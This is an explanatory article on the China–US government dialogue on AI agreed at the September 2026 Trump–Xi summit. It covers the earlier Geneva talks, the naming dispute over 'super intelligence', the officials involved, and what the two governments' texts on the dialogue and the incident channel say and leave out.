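# The China–US dialogue on AI agreed at the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

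## The two governments' earlier talks on AI and the terms they use

The China–US dialogue on AI is a series of talks between the two governments on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to establish it during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. They also agreed to open a channel through which each government can alert the other to a serious incident involving AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, covers AI in three sentences, as the seventh of eight items, and gives November 2026 as the date of the next exchange. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal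 Relationship with China* (2026), called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while the Chinese text uses the term "AI".

Xi and then-President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Officials from the two governments met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks.

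Chinese models were some months behind American ones by late 2026. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models, which are American, by about three months. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that models anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, lagged by six to seven months. Neither comparison includes the stronger models that American companies have built but not released.

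### Who speaks for each government

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is Trump's chief negotiator with China. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the two countries' standing talks on tariffs and related disputes. The first AI session of 2026 took place within that mechanism. Bessent is also due to chair a new Board of Investment. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China expected the board to give the Treasury more say over where Chinese companies may invest. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, is the cabinet-level official responsible for trade agreements. When reporters asked in May 2026 whether the two countries would extend their trade truce, Greer answered, "We'll see about that."

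China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, sits on the Political Bureau, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, and handles the political relationship. He briefed the journalists travelling with Xi in September, according to Wang Qi's (2026) Global Times report, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. The foreign ministry publishes China's accounts of leaders' meetings and takes questions at regular briefings. The commerce ministry speaks on trade and on China's own export restrictions. A statement about AI can therefore come from either ministry, depending on whether officials discussed the subject at a summit or in trade talks.

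Putting a finance minister and a vice-premier in charge is new. In the 2024 talks, the United States was represented by a White House security official and a technology diplomat, and China by a department head from the foreign ministry. The 2026 arrangement gives AI more senior attention, but it also groups AI with tariffs and chips, so a dispute over one subject could delay progress on another.

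### Readouts and fact sheets

Almost everything the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts and fact sheets. A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting, usually written within hours and not necessarily approved by the other side. Each government writes one. A fact sheet is a list of results that the White House issues mainly for an American audience. The September fact sheet opens with the words "Delivering for Americans".

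Neither document is a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. States consent to a treaty through a formal act, such as signature or ratification, and the US Constitution requires the president to get the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. One government writes a readout, and nobody signs it. A government that ignores what it announced in a readout suffers political damage, perhaps serious damage, but the other government has no treaty to invoke, and a new president can drop the matter.

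The documents are still useful as evidence. When the same words appear in both governments' accounts, officials very probably negotiated them. A point that only one government reports may also be accurate, but that government is the only source for it.

### The 2023 agreement and the Geneva session

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Foreign Ministry, also records an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but lists it among areas for more "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working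 group on narcotics, without mentioning risk or safety. According to the same account, Xi complained to Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's legitimate interests.

Both governments said they had agreed to talk, but only one said what the talks were for. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and said the form and substance of the discussions remained unclear.

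The two governments took six months to arrange a session. The day before it, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the session's purpose as an exchange of views on how each government understands and tries to address the risks of advanced AI. The statement did not mention negotiating an agreement.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the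 internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

In a second White House statement of the same title (2024), issued on 15 May, Watson reported that the US side had stressed the need for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems and had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

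China's aims were broader. According to the account that Yang's department posted on WeChat, translated by the website Geopolitechs, the Chinese officials called for stronger global governance of AI with the United Nations in the leading role and objected sternly to US "restrictions and pressure" in the field. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar, told the South China Morning Post (2024) before the session that China expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions even if the United States would not cooperate on developing AI. He said China also wanted to present itself as a responsible power.

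The US government has since moved further from China's position on the role of the United Nations. On 23 September 2026, the day Xi's state visit began, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, addressed the UN Security Council and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises the speech.

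The two governments' accounts of the Geneva talks overlap very little. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that the Americans publicised their concern about misuse and the Chinese their protest over restrictions. Each government left out the other's complaint, but both described the exchange as constructive. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) recorded no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and added that nobody had expected any. Neither government announced a date for another meeting. Watson wrote of keeping lines of communication open, while the Chinese department wrote of carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

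No second session followed, and neither government's account of the next Biden–Xi summit includes a reason. Both leaders praised the dialogue there as "candid and constructive". Outside sources provide only indirect evidence of the cause. A week after the Geneva session, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the two governments could not fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship, and it pointed to China's anger over US restrictions. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, reported that China had also declined to schedule a follow-up to separate nuclear arms control talks held in November 2023. This shows only that the AI talks were not unique in stopping after a first meeting. In May 2026, the news agency AFP linked the lack of further cooperation to China's determination to narrow the American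 lead.

28 months passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official one. The change of president explains at most part of that gap. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva. Trump then governed for a year and a half before the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the coming session would be the first AI dialogue of his presidency.

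Unofficial contact continued through a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security, in which scholars from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing took part without negotiating for their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival through tense periods to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since people in both capitals thought AI could make unintended escalation more likely. This is Brookings' favourable account of its own project, but such meetings do let specialists try out ideas before officials take them up.

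### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The most specific commitment of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima alongside the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says both presidents endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

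The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that warn of an attack or select targets, and not conventional weapons. The leaders did not define human control or offer any way to check it. Their wording does not rule out an arrangement in which software judges that missiles are on their way and recommends a launch, and a president has a few minutes to approve it, because a human would still make the decision. The sentence does not mention AI, though both governments placed it in their paragraphs on the subject.

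According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop AI "in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omits this. Both readouts say that the leaders wanted more international cooperation on AI and that their governments had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly.

Even that one sentence seems to have been hard to negotiate. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, cited earlier reports that the United States had been pressing a reluctant China to agree, and suggested that this reluctance might explain why the sentence comes so late in the Chinese readout. Sullivan called the statement a starting point, which military officials on both sides would still have to flesh out. Biden had two months left in office, and VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*,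 from Vietnam's state radio, noted at the time that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

### What the US government means by "super intelligence"

In the AI industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, refers to a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", two capitalized words, as a new name for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the older term came into use (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion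 among federal agencies*).

The definition stayed the same when the name changed. In the order, SI covers whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence. The law defines this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. That includes programs that suggest films as well as frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. The US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its name does not mean that the two governments have agreed to negotiate over machines more intelligent than people.

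The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers from now on. Wiley explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term unless Congress or the agencies amend them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump also gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

The US government was still using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in early December. Giella found a State Department page that describes Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen AI supply chains, as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. Trump has called people who keep using "AI" "the enemy".

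## From the Beijing summit in May 2026 to the first talks in New York

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the first by an American president since his own trip in 2017. Trade, Taiwan and the war in Iran took up most of the public discussion, but Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking".

Bessent said the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). He said Washington did not want to "stifle innovation" and would start from "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world". David Lawder of Reuters reported that Bessent considered it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China in AI. Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails on how people develop and use AI because the United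 States was ahead.

### Fear of hacking after Claude Mythos Preview

Analysts linked the new interest in talks to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from public release that spring to stop hackers from exploiting it. On the day the visit began, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), which said that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

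Bessent had made a similar connection before the summit. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), he told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". He had also warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Bank security is part of the Treasury's job, so Bessent had both departmental and diplomatic reasons to care about Mythos.

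Chinese officials took longer to worry about Mythos. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute recalled that they first treated it as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to agree on practices against misuse and on communication in a crisis. She also expected Beijing to push forward with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

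Bessent's concern with non-state actors left out the two states' hacking of each other. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous AI espionage campaign that hackers affiliated with China had aimed at 30 organisations. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, he said he had, and added, "what they do, we do too." The Fudan researchers thought Bessent's choice of subject made talks easier because it gave the two governments a common threat without requiring either to restrain itself.

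### What the two governments announced in May

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, issued on 17 May, does not mention AI. It lists China's purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods, Chinese promises on rare earths, and two new bodies, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment.

Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a briefing that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", AFP reported. Guo gave no date. CSIS noted at the time that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump had been much vaguer in an interview on the way home, saying that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

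The May agreement was less well documented than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2023, which both governments recorded in their readouts. There is little reason to doubt that it existed, since Bessent announced the talks and Guo confirmed them five days later. But the two governments had no common text, and Bessent and Guo described different commitments. Bessent wanted to keep models out of the wrong hands, while Guo spoke of "the development and governance of AI" and of its service to human civilisation. Guo's description was close to the broad agenda China had brought to Geneva.

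### What each side wanted from the talks

The Fudan University researchers read Bessent's remarks as an attempt to set the world's rules for AI from a position of strength. They thought an arrangement with China could serve as a model for other regulators, including the European Union's. They also noted that Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us" while describing their AI industry as very advanced, and thought this ambiguity gave him flexibility.

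American specialists were more suspicious of China's reasons. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, believes China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He would hold a narrow dialogue on safety while tightening export controls, so that the United States could choose its own AI rules first and then press China to adopt them.

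Lee's and McGuire's accounts are compatible, because a government can fear AI-enabled attacks and still ask for concessions before it cooperates against them. CSIS similarly found that each government wants the best models for its own companies but fears what those models can do, and that neither has worked out how to manage this tension at home.

### Preparations from June to September

Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On 21 July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments were planning talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. The other participants, the location and the agenda were still undecided. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said China would need the coming month to decide which ministries should send officials. China reportedly wanted technical rather than political discussions.

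Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected little from a first meeting. He thought the officials would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

The only high-level contact on record that summer dealt with trade. In late July, Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that they discussed rare earths, farm goods and the two new boards, and does not list AI among the subjects. The call was cordial, but in the same week the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security.

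Reuters then reported that a dialogue "devoted exclusively to AI" would take place in mid-September. One source said the United States had suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and to share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. In Laurie Chen's version of the story, a Treasury spokesperson told Reuters that no such meeting was planned. In GDN Online's version, *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a White House official said none was planned for mid-September.

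Bessent confirmed on 16 September that AI would be on the agenda in New York that weekend. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote him as open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". By "bifurcation" he presumably meant a split into separate American and Chinese technologies. He expected to cover both closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

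Open-weight models complicate the aim Bessent had announced in May. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot keep criminals from using them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a strict rule against letting non-state actors have powerful models would affect Chinese companies most. In July, Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. According to Quartz, however, Chinese officials were already discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models, and American officials were exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

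### The New York talks of 20 September

Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump was due to receive Xi at the White House. He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, China's international trade representative, and Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the two delegations entered by separate side doors at about 10:30 a.m. The Chinese officials left shortly before 8 p.m.

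The day's talks covered several subjects besides AI. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists the trade truce due to expire in November, rare earths, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and American economic pressure on Iran. Neither government disclosed how much of the day was spent on AI.

Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. It was the first concrete proposal from the renewed talks, and he said the leaders would consider it at their summit. He compared AI to other cross-border activity and argued for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*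 (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to meet again, though Bessent gave no details.

Greer announced that the two governments had agreed to put the Board of Trade into operation. He also said that American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI discussions.

China's first account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on the talks: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It does not mention the American proposal. On 24 September, the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries his statement, which does not describe what the officials discussed.

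The word "first" applies only to that mechanism. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports the same statement and dates the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI to Geneva in 2024. The statement also resolves the conflicting reports from before the meeting. The two governments discussed AI in September, but as part of a trade round, so the American denials of a separate AI meeting were consistent with what happened.

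George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the agreement to keep talking was significant and that other countries might copy a notification mechanism. Before the meeting, Kurt Campbell, who chairs the same firm and was deputy secretary of state under Biden, had said that a truce lasting through the end of the year was one of the few things to hope for in the short term.

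### The argument over putting finance and trade officials in charge

All five officials whom reporters named at the New York talks work mainly on finance or trade. Technical advisers may have attended unnoticed, but the officials who could make commitments were tariff negotiators.

Defending the choice, a senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer are "the point guys on China". The trade teams also meet regularly. Their September round was the eighth, whereas the Geneva delegations met only once. Bessent had also helped to repair relations between Anthropic and the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon, and people familiar with the matter said that private companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. David Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March. The Fudan researchers say this is partly why the Treasury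 secretary spoke for the United States on AI in Beijing.

Both lead negotiators have access to their presidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the New York talks, describes the Treasury as close to Trump and says he personally gave Bessent authority over the trade negotiations. He Lifeng sits on the Political Bureau, and his network has influence in the state planning commission, which has been gaining power over AI policy.

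The same analysis makes the most detailed case against the arrangement. It identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the officials who understand frontier models best have little power, and the powerful ones cannot assess the models. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's staff is small. The US government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

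Other American expertise sits in agencies even further removed from the Treasury. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. An executive order of June 2026 put national security agencies in charge of a new classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Companies take part voluntarily and may give the government up to 30 days' access before a release.

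He Lifeng's authority is similarly limited. The commerce ministry can use trade tools, but it has no authority over China's military, security services or industrial planners. Another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, who ranks higher in the party, oversees science and technology. The internet regulator clears generative AI services for public use, and the armed forces follow AI through a separate system. China also lacks a direct counterpart to the American testing centre. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its member institutes do. Asia Society suggested that the presence of Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would be a sign of how seriously Beijing took the technical side, but he was not among the delegates Caixin named.

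How much this matters depends on what the talks are for. Two politicians can agree that their governments should warn each other of accidents, but the agenda Singer proposed would require specialists. He wanted officials to compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, including "red teams" who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he also wanted them to withhold specialised knowledge in fields such as biology, as well as the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data. A negotiator without technical advice would struggle to tell a useful disclosure from a dangerous one. Singer therefore urged the US government to work closely with AI companies while staying alert to their commercial interests.

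The evidence from the Geneva talks is ambiguous on this point. Singer recalls that the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society blames the failure on generalists in both delegations, who had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to deal with frontier models. If Singer is right, expertise on one side was not enough. On either account, putting more senior people in charge solves only part of the problem.

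Military questions fit the arrangement least well, and no single American department suits both military and commercial subjects. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural choice for the part of the dialogue on weapons and escalation, but doubts that arms control officials could handle rules for testing and releasing commercial models, where companies have a great deal of money at stake.

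The other objection is that negotiators who handle AI and trade together may make concessions on one to gain something on the other. Singer warned in May against any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Fudan University researchers also linked chips to the AI dialogue, calling them "the most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity".

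Greer said that chip controls were not part of the AI agenda. But in the same round, according to China Daily, the negotiators discussed extending the trade truce, under which the United States had suspended until 10 November 2026 its export restrictions on companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The same negotiators were therefore also dealing with export controls as a trade issue, although nobody has reported that either side offered a concession on AI in return for one on trade.

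## What the two governments' September texts say

Each government published its own account of Xi's visit. The White House fact sheet is time-stamped 11:29 p.m. on Friday 25 September in Washington, late morning on Saturday in Beijing. China did not comment immediately, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry published its list of outcomes less than five hours after the fact sheet, and an English version about two hours after that.

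### The eight outcomes

The ministry's English text has eight numbered items. In brief, they are:

1. an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity"
2. support for each other as hosts of the APEC and G20 summits, which both leaders intend to attend
3. a shared position that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons and that nobody may charge tolls on international waterways
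4. the memory of China and the United States as allies in the Second World War
5. trade, including the new Board of Trade, a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and an extension of what negotiators had agreed earlier in Kuala Lumpur
6. joint operations against drug traffickers
7. the AI dialogue and the incident channel
8. the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta

Below the list, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers in China.

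The item on AI comes after the one on drug enforcement and before the one on pandas. The order is a poor guide to importance, since the wartime alliance comes before the tariff deal. The commitments in each item are a better guide. Most of the eight items record a shared position, a past event or a plan to attend a summit. Only those on trade and AI give the two governments new bodies or procedures to work through.

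The trade item is much more specific than the AI item. The tariff cuts apply to $30 billion of goods in each direction, and CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026) describes them as the clearest breakthrough of the visit. The two governments had also extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, according to the Reuters report *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026).

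The White House fact sheet includes much of what is on the Chinese list and adds commercial results. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, mentions a Chinese agreement to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and continuing work on American concerns about rare earth supplies.

### The wording on AI

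The ministry's AI item is 45 words long in English. The White House passage is about the same length, with an additional sentence about what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times report, quotes both. The Chinese original is in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) on 求是网, the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry, English version | Chinese original, in translation |
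|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
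| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the two English passages match almost sentence for sentence, so officials very probably agreed on the wording before either government published it. In May, the governments had no common text, and in 2023 only the American readout gave the purpose of the talks.

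It is also possible that the ministry's translators borrowed from the White House's English text, which had been public for almost seven hours. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English news flash published less than an hour before the ministry's version, has looser phrasing, such as "next round" and "AI-related incidents". But the Chinese original makes the same three points in the same order, so the two governments' accounts of what they had agreed to do match regardless of who drafted the English.

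The clearest substantive difference between the texts is whether the dialogue already exists. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, while the ministry described an agreement to establish it. Both governments treated the incident channel as not yet set up.

The leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. The September texts added written US confirmation, the month of the next meeting, and the channel for the dialogue.

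#### Why the November meeting is the "next" one

The governments had only just established the dialogue, so the phrase "next exchange" implies that they were counting an earlier one. The obvious candidate is the New York trade talks of 20 September, which included AI, according to Xinhua.

The Chinese wording supports this reading. The ministry used the same noun, 对话 ("dialogue"), for the series of talks and for the November session, which it called the "next dialogue". Xi also told Trump on 24 September that the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

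If New York counts as the first session, it is unclear who is in charge of the AI dialogue, because that session was part of a trade round. The ministry's list puts the trade mechanism under item 5 and AI under item 7, which might mean the AI dialogue would become a separate track. Neither government said so or named anyone to lead it.

#### "Exchange views" on "risks and benefits"

An exchange of views requires each government to explain its position and listen to the other's, but not to negotiate, reach a conclusion or change what it does. The Biden White House described the purpose of the 2024 Geneva session in the same way.

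Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, stated the American limits explicitly after the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

China has wanted the United Nations to lead on AI since at least the Geneva talks and has been recruiting support for its own approach. In July 2026, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have joined, according to a CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). CNN describes it as a rival to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain programme, which more than two dozen countries and the European Union have joined. The two governments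 disagree so much about who should make the rules that an exchange of views may have been the most they could both accept.

The phrase "risks and benefits" lets each government raise its own concerns. The American readout of the 2023 Biden–Xi meeting mentioned only risks. Bessent's worry about hackers and other non-state actors falls under "risks". "Benefits" is closer to China's interest in AI development, and Chinese officials could use the word to argue that export controls deny China those benefits.

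#### "By November" and "in November"

Berkowitz also reported the American date as "by November". Read strictly, this means before November begins, and Sputnik's Chinese summary translates it that way (11月前). On that reading, a meeting in October would have met only the American deadline, and a meeting in mid-November only the Chinese one.

The difference is probably just loose drafting. Both leaders planned to attend the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, so that was a natural month for officials to meet.

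### The disagreement over the name

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any such agreement in its list and used the ordinary term for AI, 人工智能, throughout.

A reporter asked the ministry about this on 26 September. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respects its choice of term. The spokesperson did not say whether Xi had agreed to the name or whether China would use it.

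Reuters made the reply sound warmer than it was by reporting that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of the new term. The Chinese transcript, in 求是网's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), uses the verb 重视, "to take seriously", and applies it to the American "position" (立场). This does not necessarily mean that China shares the position. The spokesperson also used 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in the answer.

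The spokesperson ended the reply by saying that AI was still developing and that the parties could discuss it further and "seek consensus". This is the best evidence that the two presidents had not agreed on a name.

The White House is therefore the only source for the agreement. Xi may have told Trump he did not object to the American term, and American officials may then have written this up as a joint decision. That is a guess, but it fits both accounts.

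For now, the disagreement does not affect what the dialogue covers, because US law defines both terms the same way. But if the new definition Trump has asked for is narrower or broader, the US might not count the same events as "SI incidents" that China counts as "AI incidents". Officials would have to resolve this difference before they could rely on the channel.

### What the texts leave out

Neither government published a list of topics for the dialogue. "Risks" could include cyberattacks, biological weapons, accidents in military systems or the loss of human control over AI, and the two governments may prioritize these differently. Neither said whether specialists from AI companies or testing institutes would take part.

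There is no schedule after November. The texts do not say how often or where the dialogue will meet, or whether officials will publish anything about the results.

Neither government accepted a limit on the development or use of AI. Neither promised to test models before release, keep certain systems from the public, or slow development. With no limits to verify, the texts contain no arrangements for inspections or for sharing test results.

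The incident channel is just as undefined. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The shortness of the documents does not fully explain these gaps, because they still give a figure for tariff cuts and, on the American side, a tonnage for coal and the years in which China will buy it. The governments were willing to publish some details of a deal where negotiators had settled them. The negotiators had probably not settled the details on AI, although the governments could also have kept some of them confidential.

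This left outsiders with two things to check: whether officials held another AI meeting in November, and whether the channel came into operation.

### Whether an agreement to talk is an achievement

Most early coverage of the summit was unenthusiastic. The Manila Times described more "pomp than substance", and Reuters reported personal diplomacy rather than big public breakthroughs. On AI, CNN found "little substance" and noted that both the dialogue and the channel had been under discussion before the leaders met.

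Greer, one of the American negotiators, seemed to agree. He said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He had been present in New York when the United States proposed an incident channel, so the summit's AI results would not have been new to him.

George Chen of The Asia Group told CNN that the two countries lack trust. He said Beijing still believes Washington wants to contain China's rise in AI, and that this belief will affect how quickly they work together and on what. A few days earlier, Chen had called the agreement to keep talking significant.

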